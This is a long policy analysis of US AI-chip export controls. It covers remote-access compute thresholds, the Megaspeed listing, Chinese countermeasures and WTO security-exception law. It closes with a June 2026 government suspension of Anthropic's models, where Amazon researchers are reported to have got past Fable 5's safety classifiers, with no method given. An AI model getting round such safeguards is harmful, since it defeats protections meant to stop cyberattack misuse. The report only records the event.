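By a rough calculation, a customer just under the threshold could train a model with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a training run that achieves 40% of this theoretical speed would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ per second. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips more than ten years. The threshold therefore covers projects far smaller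 than a frontier training run.

One reason to set the allowance low is that BIS wants to control both training and running models, and running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Another is that a customer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. The rule partly addresses this by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Data centres with no such link each appear to have their own allowance.

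The law firms also describe differently whose compute is added together. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies" from embargoed states, and Wiley to compute for "an entity". Suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. If the operator has to add them together, the total of 1,000 chips exceeds the threshold, although no customer has enough to train a large model. If it counts each customer separately, none comes close to the threshold. Morrison Foerster expects companies to address both the threshold and the method of adding up in their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027.

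If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it played no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing this before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Many of them could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions as grounds for thinking the business was lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable. The rule also removes the usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content from US control.

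Under the five-country exemption, a US cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but even an American company needs one if it knows that it will rent more than 760 H100s' worth of computing power to a Shanghai developer. The licence requirement covers chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, so renting chips that stay in Virginia to the same developer appears to fall outside this control. If the danger is what the developer does with the computing power, the only clear reason Virginia would be safer than Malaysia is that American authorities can inspect the Virginian data centre and serve a warrant on its operator.

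The rule also affects chip design. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that advanced chips a foundry makes for an outside designer are restricted AI chips, unless the designer has approved status or the foundry rebuts the presumption in another way. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it for some designers, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. According to Stan, the tighter checks apply to designers in the countries that now face a licence requirement. A Singaporean start-up with a design for a phone processor may therefore have more to prove to its foundry than a Japanese competitor.

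### Where nationality decides and where conduct does

The table shows which of the four meanings of nationality (citizenship, registration, head office and place of delivery) each American provision uses, and what else affects the outcome.

| Provision | Meaning of nationality | What turns on the product or on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to an embargoed state | Place of delivery | Chip performance; for H200-class chips, security procedures and customer screening |
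| Chips for a firm with a parent in an embargoed state or Macau | Head office of the firm or its ultimate parent | Chip performance |
| Chips delivered to the five listed countries | Place of delivery, with an exemption by head office | Reporting on exempt sales |
| Computing power rented from a data centre abroad | Head office of the customer or its ultimate parent | Volume, type of use, supplier's knowledge and due diligence |
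| Chips that a foundry makes for an outside designer | Location of the designer or its ultimate parent | The designer's approval status |
| Help for advanced Chinese chip plants | Citizenship or residence of the helper | What the plant makes |
| Entity List | None in form, since BIS names the company | Finding of risk |

The table does not list place of registration. Going by the wording of the rule's summary, a Singapore-registered subsidiary of a California company can use the US exemption, but a company registered in Delaware cannot if it runs its business from Singapore and has no American parent.

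The right-hand column has more in it than critics of the controls might expect, but most of its entries only narrow a rule that begins with nationality. For example, a data centre in Norway could rent 100,000 H100s to a Brazilian company without triggering the remote-access control, but renting 761 to a Chinese company would exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and trigger it. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold is not subject to the control, but above it, the company's record matters only if officials choose to consider it. BIS has promised to review applications above the threshold case by case, so a customer with open records and a harmless purpose may do better than one without, depending on what officials accept as proof.

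Due diligence also mixes conduct and nationality. It governs how suppliers behave, whatever their nationality, but much of what they must check is who owns the customer. A data centre could check ownership thoroughly without ever asking what its customers were training.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems comes closest to a rule about conduct, because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. An AI agreement could exempt other uses too, and let customers of any nationality qualify by showing that their work falls within one of them. A regulator would still need some record of what runs on the chips to confirm that a customer who claimed to be ranking videos was not training a language model.

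### Megaspeed

BIS cites diversion as its reason for requiring licenses for exports to the five countries. The best-known diversion allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was one of Nvidia's bigger customers. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US investigators have spent more than a year examining whether the company passed advanced chips to China. Federal prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation, and Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion.

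On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for every item under US export regulations, and officials will review their applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS does not state in the rule that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

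Megaspeed's nationality is also disputed. BIS lists the main company under Singapore and Stanciuc calls it a Singapore company, but Johnson calls it Chinese. Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for its Singapore and Thai entities. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, it has needed a licence since 2023. If it is independent and Singaporean, it needed none until the November rule, and the supplier's only safeguard was to ask what it did with its chips. An Entity List entry applies to the company it names, whoever owns it, so it does not depend on the company's nationality.

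A company can also contest a listing more easily than a rule based on its parent's headquarters, because it can petition a committee of government departments to remove it from the list. But listing can be slow. Seventeen months passed between the date when Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and the listing. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that the Commerce Department had not acted; as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it, "commerce has the pen". BIS listed Megaspeed a week after it had imposed a licence requirement on every non-American buyer in five countries.

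Supporters of the country rule can use that delay to argue that regulators are too slow to catch bad buyers one at a time. But much of the evidence against Megaspeed, whatever its strength, was available to officials before the country rule existed, and the delay seems to have come from a dispute inside the government. A country rule doesn't resolve such disputes, and it gives the same agency thousands of ordinary applications to process. Once the listing came, it took effect quickly. Malaysian authorities advised data centres not to host or serve the seven firms, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

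### China's own controls

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the November rule. China has many possible countermeasures. It passed a general export control law in 2020 and has since built a licensing system that resembles the American one in several respects, including its reach into other countries.

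Beijing moved first on AI software. In August 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of exports that need a licence. Washington was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm. In 2026 BIS exempted recommender systems from its controls on rented computing power because it saw little security risk in them. Although China was controlling exports of algorithms and the United States was controlling access to computing power, a treaty that needed a common list of sensitive AI technology would run into disagreement over recommender systems early.

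China's strongest position is in minerals, because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, chipmaking machines and many other products. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and magnets containing them, to any country. The rule treats all countries equally in its wording, but officials decide each application and could favour one country over another. Outsiders would have to compare approval rates and waiting times to detect this.

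Other Chinese measures apply only to named targets. In December 2024 the Commerce Ministry barred exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in some chips and optical equipment. The ministry suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce.

The closest parallel to the American rules is a package that China announced on 9 October 2025. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the value. China would also have reviewed case by case any supply of rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, or for AI research with potential military uses. Subsidiaries with a majority owner on China's control lists would have faced the same restrictions as the owner. Within a month, China suspended the package until 10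 November 2026. Its design mirrors the American foreign direct product rule and ownership test, and it likewise uses a supplier's dominance in one input to control sales between other countries.

An agreement that covered only equal access to AI chips would bind the United States and the few places that make advanced chips, but leave China free to ration the materials that go into them. American negotiators would have reason to ask that the agreement cover these materials too. China would have reason to refuse, or to demand chipmaking equipment in return, which the United States restricts even more tightly than chips.

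### Why there is no shared list

Export control officials have long used common lists. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc and China. By the end it had 17 members, most of them in NATO. They agreed on lists of controlled goods, and a member that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive sale needed the consent of all the others. The controls sometimes failed. In the 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Still, the members had a common adversary and could say openly that the controls were aimed at it.

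The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, and its 42 members include Russia. Its founding document provides that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each government decides for itself which sales to license and to whom.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has not produced a list for AI chips, mainly because any change requires consensus. Many members have imposed export controls on Russia, which is also a member, since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and this gives Russia a strong reason to block new ones. The existing list is also poorly suited to AI chips. Its entry for computers is based on performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, whereas AI chips do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer.

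Membership is also a problem, because China, Taiwan and all five countries in the November rule are outside the arrangement. A new entry on the list would not commit Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, or the countries where BIS fears diversion. Even the members that distrust China disagree about how much to restrict it. Japan and the Netherlands tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after long talks with Washington, but through national measures that name no target country.

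The United States has since tried to coordinate export controls outside Wassenaar. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on certain quantum computing and chipmaking items, with a licence exception for countries that adopt equivalent controls. A government can qualify by changing its law, which it cannot do under the five-country list or the headquarters test. However, the United States alone decides whether the foreign law is equivalent, and a company's eligibility depends on the country it is in, whatever its own record.

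## Testing a chip control against world trade law

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. Its complaint, DS615, raises most of the legal questions that a chip rule in an AI agreement would raise. A WTO panel, usually three trade experts, normally decides first whether the measure breaches a WTO agreement and, if so, whether an exception excuses the breach. The complaining state has to prove the breach, and the defending state has to prove that its exception applies.

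### Breach: Articles I and XI

Article I of the GATT, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, covers "all rules and formalities" connected with exporting, including export licences. An H100 chip bound for Shanghai is the same product as one bound for Osaka. If only the Shanghai chip needs a licence, the Osaka chip has an advantage that Article I requires the United States to give the Shanghai chip too. China could challenge the licence requirement without showing that any sale had been refused. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) explains that a state may challenge a rule "as such", for what it requires officials to do, and that WTO law presumes that a breach does harm.

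Jaffe nevertheless doubts that a claim under Article I would succeed, because no panel has ruled on whether the article applies to security-based export controls. Governments came closest to deciding this in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about an American licensing system that burdened Eastern Europe most. The American delegate answered that Article I did not require uniform formalities for security restrictions. Cuba's delegate thought the question didn't need an answer because the security exception in Article XXI overrode Article I. The chairman put the case to a vote largely on that basis, and Czechoslovakia lost 17 to 1.

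Jaffe also notes that the United States, the European Union and Japan did not invoke Article I when they challenged China's export limits on rare earths. This is weak evidence, because China's quotas capped total exports without favoring any destination, so the complainants had little basis for an MFN claim.

Article XI is a better fit. Its ban covers export restrictions "whether made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". Earlier rulings make it difficult for the United States to argue that the drafters meant licences that share out a quota, not licences that let officials check a buyer. In 1988 a GATT panel held that Japan had restricted exports of semiconductors by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 a panel on Indian import rules held that a licence which officials are free to refuse is a restriction by its nature. BIS is free to refuse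 the licences it reviews, and for many Chinese buyers it starts from a presumption of refusal.

A 2012 decision by WTO members also supports the reading that Article XI covers security controls. It requires members to notify all their quantitative restrictions and name the WTO provision that justifies each one, and the WTO's guide to these notifications lists Article XXI among the possible justifications. A security control would need no justification if Article XI did not cover it. Jaffe knows of no American notification of the chip controls, though China has not complained about the omission.

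The January 2026 policy on sales to China makes the American position even harder to defend, because its 50% limit on shipments is a quota in the ordinary sense of the word.

Article XI also covers some rules that Article I does not clearly cover. If Nvidia needs a licence to send chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Norway, the rule does not favour any destination over Norway, but it restricts exports to Norwegian territory, so Norway could complain under Article XI. Malaysia or Brazil could challenge the November 2026 rule under both articles, because their buyers need licences and buyers in Japan do not.

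In a dispute over Chinese raw materials, a panel held that a licensing system is not a further breach if it only carries out a restriction that an exception justifies. China lost on this point because its officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents from applicants. A government that expects to rely on an exception therefore has a legal reason, besides fairness, to publish the criteria its licensing officers use.

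### The general exceptions and the shrimp rulings

METI, Japan's trade ministry, groups the GATT's two articles of exceptions together as "justifiable reasons" for a measure that would otherwise break the rules. Article XXI covers security, and Article XX covers other public aims, such as protecting human life and health and conserving exhaustible natural resources. The United States has defended its chip controls on security grounds alone, but an agreement to prevent AI accidents might need to rely on Article XX. That article's opening condition is the closest thing in trade law to a general standard for when a state may treat countries differently.

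Under that condition, a state may not apply its measure so as to cause "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or use it as a disguised restriction on trade. The leading case is US – Shrimp. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, so American law required American trawlers to fit their nets with a trapdoor that lets turtles escape. The United States then banned shrimp from any country it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

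In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, accepted the aim of the American shrimp import ban, which was to protect sea turtles, but rejected the way the United States pursued it. To be certified, a country had to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, regardless of conditions in its own waters. American officials turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the approved trapdoor in its nets. The United States had negotiated seriously with states in the Americas but hardly at all with the four complainants, and had given some Caribbean and Atlantic countries three years to adapt while others had four months. Applicants got no hearing and no written reasons.

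The United States kept the ban and rewrote the guidelines. A country could now qualify if its own programme was comparable in effectiveness to the American one. Malaysia objected that this still made access depend on American approval of its policies. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, which had by then made serious efforts to negotiate a turtle conservation agreement with Indian Ocean countries. The United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

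The November 2026 rule would do badly under these rulings. A careful Malaysian importer is in the same position as a careful trawler crew from an uncertified country, and Malaysia cannot get off the list by improving its controls. Under a version that borrowed from the 2001 guidelines, the United States would assess whether Malaysia's own permits and inspections prevent chip diversion about as well as American licences do. It would also give Malaysia notice and reasons, and offer every listed country the same chance to negotiate.

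### The security exception, limb by limb

Article XXI has no such opening condition, which is one reason governments prefer it. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints the text beside its counterparts for services and intellectual property. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could therefore refuse to show a panel its intelligence on diversion, but it would then have less evidence to support its case.

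Paragraph (b), the part relevant to chips, allows any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must fall under at least one of three headings, which lawyers call limbs.

The nuclear exception covers actions relating to fissionable materials and the materials they come from. Chips can help design a warhead, but they are neither of these, and nobody has seriously defended the chip controls on this ground.

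The military-supply clause covers traffic in arms, and traffic in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A government worried about shell companies could rely on the word "indirectly", but the purpose requirement makes the clause harder to apply to most AI chips, which go to firms that have never supplied an army.

The emergency clause covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Most of the litigation has been about these words.

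Paragraph (c) separately protects action that a state takes to carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. This would cover a chip embargo that the Security Council had ordered. China can veto such an order, so a state cannot use the paragraph to defend a control aimed at China.

The GATS version, Article XIV *bis*, differs in ways that matter for rented computing power, which is a service. Its military exception covers only the supply of services "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment" and does not cover arms traffic. A state that uses the exception must also inform the WTO's services council as fully as it can, and do so again when the measure ends. If China challenged the remote-access control under the GATS, the United States would have to connect ordinary commercial cloud contracts with provisioning the Chinese military, or prove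 an emergency. Article 73 of TRIPS follows the GATT text almost word for word.

### Who decides whether the exception applies

The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" make Article XXI self-judging, so a panel can only note that a state has invoked it. It took this position in other countries' cases as well as its own. In June 2020 it backed Japan, which had invoked the exception for its limits on exports of chip materials to South Korea, as Monicken reported in *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception* (2020). South Korea dropped its complaint against Japan in 2023 without a ruling.

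The argument has some force. Panels have no access to intelligence files, and a government is unlikely to sell a rival something it regards as a weapons component because a panel thought the danger overstated. But if the state alone decides when the exception applies, it can make any trade barrier lawful by citing security. *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy*, a Stanford paper on the chip dispute, describes the exception as, on its face, "the ultimate loophole."

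A WTO panel first ruled on the national security exception in Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019). After its conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied only that the panel had no power to review the matter.

The panel held that "which it considers" covers a state's judgement that its action is necessary and, in general, its choice of what its essential security interests are, but not whether one of the limbs applies. It reasoned that the limbs exist to confine a state's discretion and could not do so if the same state decided whether they applied. Whether there is a war is also a fact that an outsider can establish. The panel found support in the negotiations of 1947, when an American delegate warned that an exception for security interests in general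 "would permit anything under the sun".

It then defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic differences do not count as an emergency unless they give rise to military interests or interests in law and public order.

Good faith also requires a state to say what security interest it is protecting, in more detail the further its emergency is from armed conflict. It also requires the measure to be at least a plausible way of protecting that interest. The panel warned against states relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests.

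Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict, and restrictions on traffic across the Ukrainian border were plausibly connected to it. The panel considered it irrelevant which side was responsible for the emergency. A state that caused a crisis can therefore still rely on it to justify restrictions, so the ruling does much more to restrain states from inventing emergencies than from committing aggression.

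In Saudi Arabia – IPRs (2020), a measure failed the plausibility requirement even though the panel accepted that there was an emergency. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar in 2017. Its measures kept a Qatari television company from obtaining Saudi lawyers to defend its rights, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating the company's programmes on a large scale. The panel excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers because they fitted a policy of ending contact with Qataris. It found no such connection for the failure to prosecute, which also harmed rights holders from other countries.

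The United States lost the next two rulings, in December 2022. In US – Steel and Aluminium, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged tariffs that the United States had justified as necessary to keep metal industries alive for defence. US – Origin Marking concerned an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", introduced in response to China's restrictions on freedoms there. Neither panel found an emergency. The origin-marking panel looked for a "breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states", and concluded that the American concerns, though genuine, did not amount to one.

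Only the Russian report became an official WTO ruling. Neither side appealed, and members adopted it on 26 April 2019. Saudi Arabia appealed its report, and the two governments ended the dispute in 2022 after restoring relations. The United States appealed the 2022 reports in January 2023. The Appellate Body had no members by then, so the appeals remain unheard and the reports have no binding force. Lawyers still cite the reports as the best evidence of how a panel would reason.

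### How the chip dispute might come out

China's complaint relies on Articles I and XI of the GATT and adds claims on publication and administration of the rules, investment measures, patents and services. China mainly argues that the controls serve a commercial aim, quoting the policy statement in the American export control statute, which refers to keeping the country's "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". It also notes that the American control list has roughly 2,800 items, while international regimes cover about 1,800. The United States accepted consultations, the talks that must come before a panel, but insisted that national security was a political matter the WTO could not review.

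Jaffe concludes that the case is "a surprisingly close call", both on whether the controls breach the GATT and on whether Article XXI excuses them. A breach is likelier than this suggests, given the text of Article XI and the licensing rulings, so the outcome would probably depend on whether Article XXI applies.

The United States should have little trouble showing an essential security interest. No panel has yet rejected a state's account of its interest, officials described the 2024 controls as a way to impede China's military modernisation, and denying chips is an obvious means to that end. Showing an emergency in international relations would be harder. Kim reads the panels as confining the exception to war or a complete severance of relations, and by that standard the defence fails. The panel in the Russian case used a wider definition, and an American lawyer would argue that rivalry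 over Taiwan amounts to latent armed conflict or heightened tension. China could answer that relations are not near breakdown, because the United States has been licensing H200-class chips for Chinese buyers since January 2026.

Jaffe therefore recommends that the United States rely on the military-supply limb, which no panel has applied. That limb does not require a grave situation, so the United States would not have to prove a crisis with China. It would have to show that its action "relates to" military supply. The Russian panel followed US – Shrimp in reading those words to require a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. Jaffe thinks a government that has passed the plausibility test could meet this standard fairly easily, and cites a Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban.

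Kentaro Ikeda, a legal scholar whose 2021 article Jaffe draws on, proposed three factors for this limb: how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive they are and how widely civilians use them, and whether there is military tension. AI chips are highly sensitive and military tension is high, but the chips also have an enormous civilian market. Ikeda thought that a control on ordinary high-grade commercial semiconductors would need evidence that the trade in them supplied a military. It is therefore easy to defend a licence requirement for universities with defence ties, but harder to defend a rule for every company whose parent is in China, unless the government can show that it has no workable way to tell military buyers from the rest. In such a case, the evidence on hidden owners and intelligence laws would matter more than any argument about the wording.

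Czechoslovakia objected in 1949 that if goods that add to a country's "war potential" count as military supply, then nearly everything counts, because war potential extends to the whole economy. The delegates did not address this objection. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* traces the chip dispute to the same disagreement. The United States maintains that exports would help modernise the Chinese military, while China maintains that the chips are mainly for civilian use and that the buyers are commercial.

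Parts of the American rules would be difficult to defend under any limb of the security exception. Allowing chip sales to China only if American customers have enough chips protects those customers rather than military security. It resembles the kind of trade interest relabelled as a security interest that the Russian panel warned about. China lost the rare earths case partly because its quotas secured supplies for its own industry, although it had claimed to be conserving resources.

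Malaysia would have a stronger case than China. The United States has no emergency in its relations with Malaysia, so it would have to argue that chips sold there indirectly supply the Chinese military, or that its emergency with China justifies burdening a third country. In the Saudi case, the panel ruled against a measure partly because it hurt third parties. In the Russian case, the European Union argued that panels should check whether a state had properly considered third parties' interests, but the panel did not adopt that test. Malaysia could also question the exemption for American-owned buyers, since a chip diverted from one of them would be just as useful to an army.

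No WTO panel has ruled on these questions. The Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the dispute as pending and shows no panel. Taiwan cited its industry's 26% share of global semiconductor revenue in asking to join the consultations, and the United States accepted its request but refused Russia's. China has widened its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. As of Jaffe's April 2026 article, it had not asked for a panel, though WTO rules had allowed it to do so since early 2023.

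China has not given a reason. It may see little use in a ruling that the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Like the United States, it may also not want a narrow reading of Article XXI, since it has its own licensing system for rare earths.

### Legal cover for a safety treaty

Suppose forty states agree to trade advanced chips freely among themselves and to require licences for sales to all other states, because those states have not accepted the treaty's safety rules. The forty could try to justify this legally in several ways.

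Of the possible defences, the consent of the treaty's parties covers the least. They can promise not to bring WTO complaints against one another over the treaty's controls, and such a promise would usually hold, but it might not bind a WTO panel. In a 2015 dispute between Guatemala and Peru, the Appellate Body refused to treat a trade agreement between the two as having changed their WTO obligations. It said that WTO members should use the WTO's own procedures for that, such as amendments and waivers. A drafter would therefore want the AI treaty itself to penalise a party that broke its promise. The promise also wouldn't bind countries outside the treaty, which can claim under Article I the licence-free terms that the parties give each other.

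A WTO waiver could protect the AI agreement from complaints by states outside it. Under Article IX of the agreement that founded the WTO, three quarters of the members may waive an obligation in exceptional circumstances. The decision must state those circumstances, the conditions and an end date, and members must annually review any waiver that lasts more than a year. Members granted a waiver in 2003 for trade controls on conflict diamonds. In practice they seek consensus before voting, so a state that objected to the AI agreement could hold up the waiver. Members could still force a vote, though that would cause some political friction. The required end date might suit AI, since a list of dangerous chips drawn up in 2027 would be out of date within a few years.

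A state can invoke Article XXI without anyone's permission, but the exception fits some treaties much better than others. An alliance that denied chips to a military rival could point to the rival's forces under the military-supply limb and to tension between the states under the emergency limb. Members of a treaty to prevent accidents could point to neither. The danger they face might be a laboratory in a friendly country that loses control of a model, or a company anywhere that releases one able to help make a pathogen. Either could threaten essential security, which the Russian panel described as including the protection of a state's population from external threats. But the exception also requires one of the limbs, and none of them describes an accident. The laboratory is not supplying an army, and an emergency "in international relations" is a condition of relations between states. A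 state would have to wait until an accident had caused a crisis with another government, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent the accident.

The treaty's success would weaken the argument. If the United States and China signed it and inspected each other's data centres, they would struggle to claim a near-breakdown in relations with a small state that had only stayed out.

Paragraph (c) might become useful at that point. The Security Council has already ordered every state to maintain export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in Resolution 1540 of 2004. If it passed a similar resolution on dangerous AI systems, licensing rules that carried out the resolution would fall within Article XXI, whether they applied to members or outsiders. All five permanent members would have to support the resolution or abstain, so this would work only for an agreement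 that the rivals accept.

Without such a resolution, Article XX suits a treaty about accidents better. Its health exception covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Scientists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but this would not necessarily defeat the defense. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body held in 2001 that a government may choose its own level of protection and may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion. A panel would still ask whether a less restrictive measure, such as inspection or monitoring of large training runs, would protect people equally well. It would then apply Article XX's opening condition, which the American shrimp ban failed.

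An exporter could defend a rule that refused chips to any data centre without adequate safeguards, including those at home, and that let an outsider qualify with a comparable system. A rule that refused chips to all non-members, however safe, would face the objection about the trawlers with approved nets. Membership might still matter, because a non-member that admits no inspectors gives an exporter less evidence of its safety, but the exporter would have to let a non-member prove its safety in some other way. Nobody has tested Article XX on a control of this kind, and panels have been strict with governments that used it to defend export limits.

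### Enforcement

Even a state that won on every point would have trouble enforcing the ruling. WTO members adopt a panel report automatically unless all of them agree not to, or one side appeals. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, but the United States has blocked every appointment for years, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. A losing state can therefore block adoption of the report by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. Without an adopted report, the winner cannot get authorisation to retaliate.

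On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*), and it did so again in October and November. At the November meeting, Colombia presented the proposal to fill the seats on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Appointments need consensus, so the United States can block them alone. It complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also opposes the body resuming work while members are still discussing reform.

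Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals while the Appellate Body cannot hear them, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The arrangement binds only members that join, and the United States has not. China could therefore use it in a dispute with the European Union, but not in DS615, its case against the United States.

States still bring cases. At the same November meeting, Brazil, one of the five countries in the new chip rule, asked for a panel on American tariffs of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, which WTO rules allow a defendant to do only once. Brazil can expect a panel if it asks again, and a reasoned ruling might help it in negotiations even if the United States then appeals. The wait for a ruling is long by the standards of the chip industry. The WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel report in the Ukrainian case, dates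 the request for consultations to September 2016 and the published ruling to April 2019. BIS has sometimes rewritten its chip rules twice in less time.

Reform is unlikely to help soon. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found in September that members had failed to narrow their differences in the reform talks. It reported convergence only on making dispute settlement more accessible to developing countries, with no movement on that since December 2024. According to the law review article *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a key sticking point in the negotiations is whether panels may review the security exception in Article XXI(b).

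Some trade lawyers propose that states stop arguing about whether a security measure is justified. The state could keep its measure, and the states it harmed could immediately withdraw trade benefits of equal value. An AI agreement could include this rule from the start, with an arbitrator ruling only on the amount. The United States would not have to disclose its intelligence on Malaysian data centres, and Malaysia would get something in return for the chips it lost. But a rich state could accept the loss of trade benefits and keep its measure, and a small importer may have few benefits to withdraw that a large exporter would miss.

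## Who may use a model: nationality as a condition of access

People abroad can use a frontier model that stays on a US server, whereas a chip has to be shipped to them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated this remote use as an export for the first time, and it made access depend on citizenship.

### The June 2026 directive

The models came from Anthropic, an American AI company. In April it had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave the preview only to selected organisations, eventually about 200, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards,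 including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling an attack.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next 24 hours. At least five other companies also called, and officials spent hours on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat. A letter followed at about 5:20 p.m., and by 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

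According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

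A quick identity check would not have solved the problem. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If 200 million of them were foreign nationals and the check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 200,000 would still have had access, and each grant of access would have been an unlicensed export.

Some early testers kept access to the older preview of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, names two American companies among them, Dragos and Cisco.

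*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown. A Brazilian engineer at an approved American company could now use Mythos 5, but a Brazilian company could not, so access in effect depended on the user's employer rather than citizenship. The department's letter did not mention Fable 5, and for four days the public still could not use it, although it had more safeguards than the Mythos 5 model available to the selected organisations.

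Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's list of commitments includes early government access to test new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious misuse, and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

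### Two accounts of the reason

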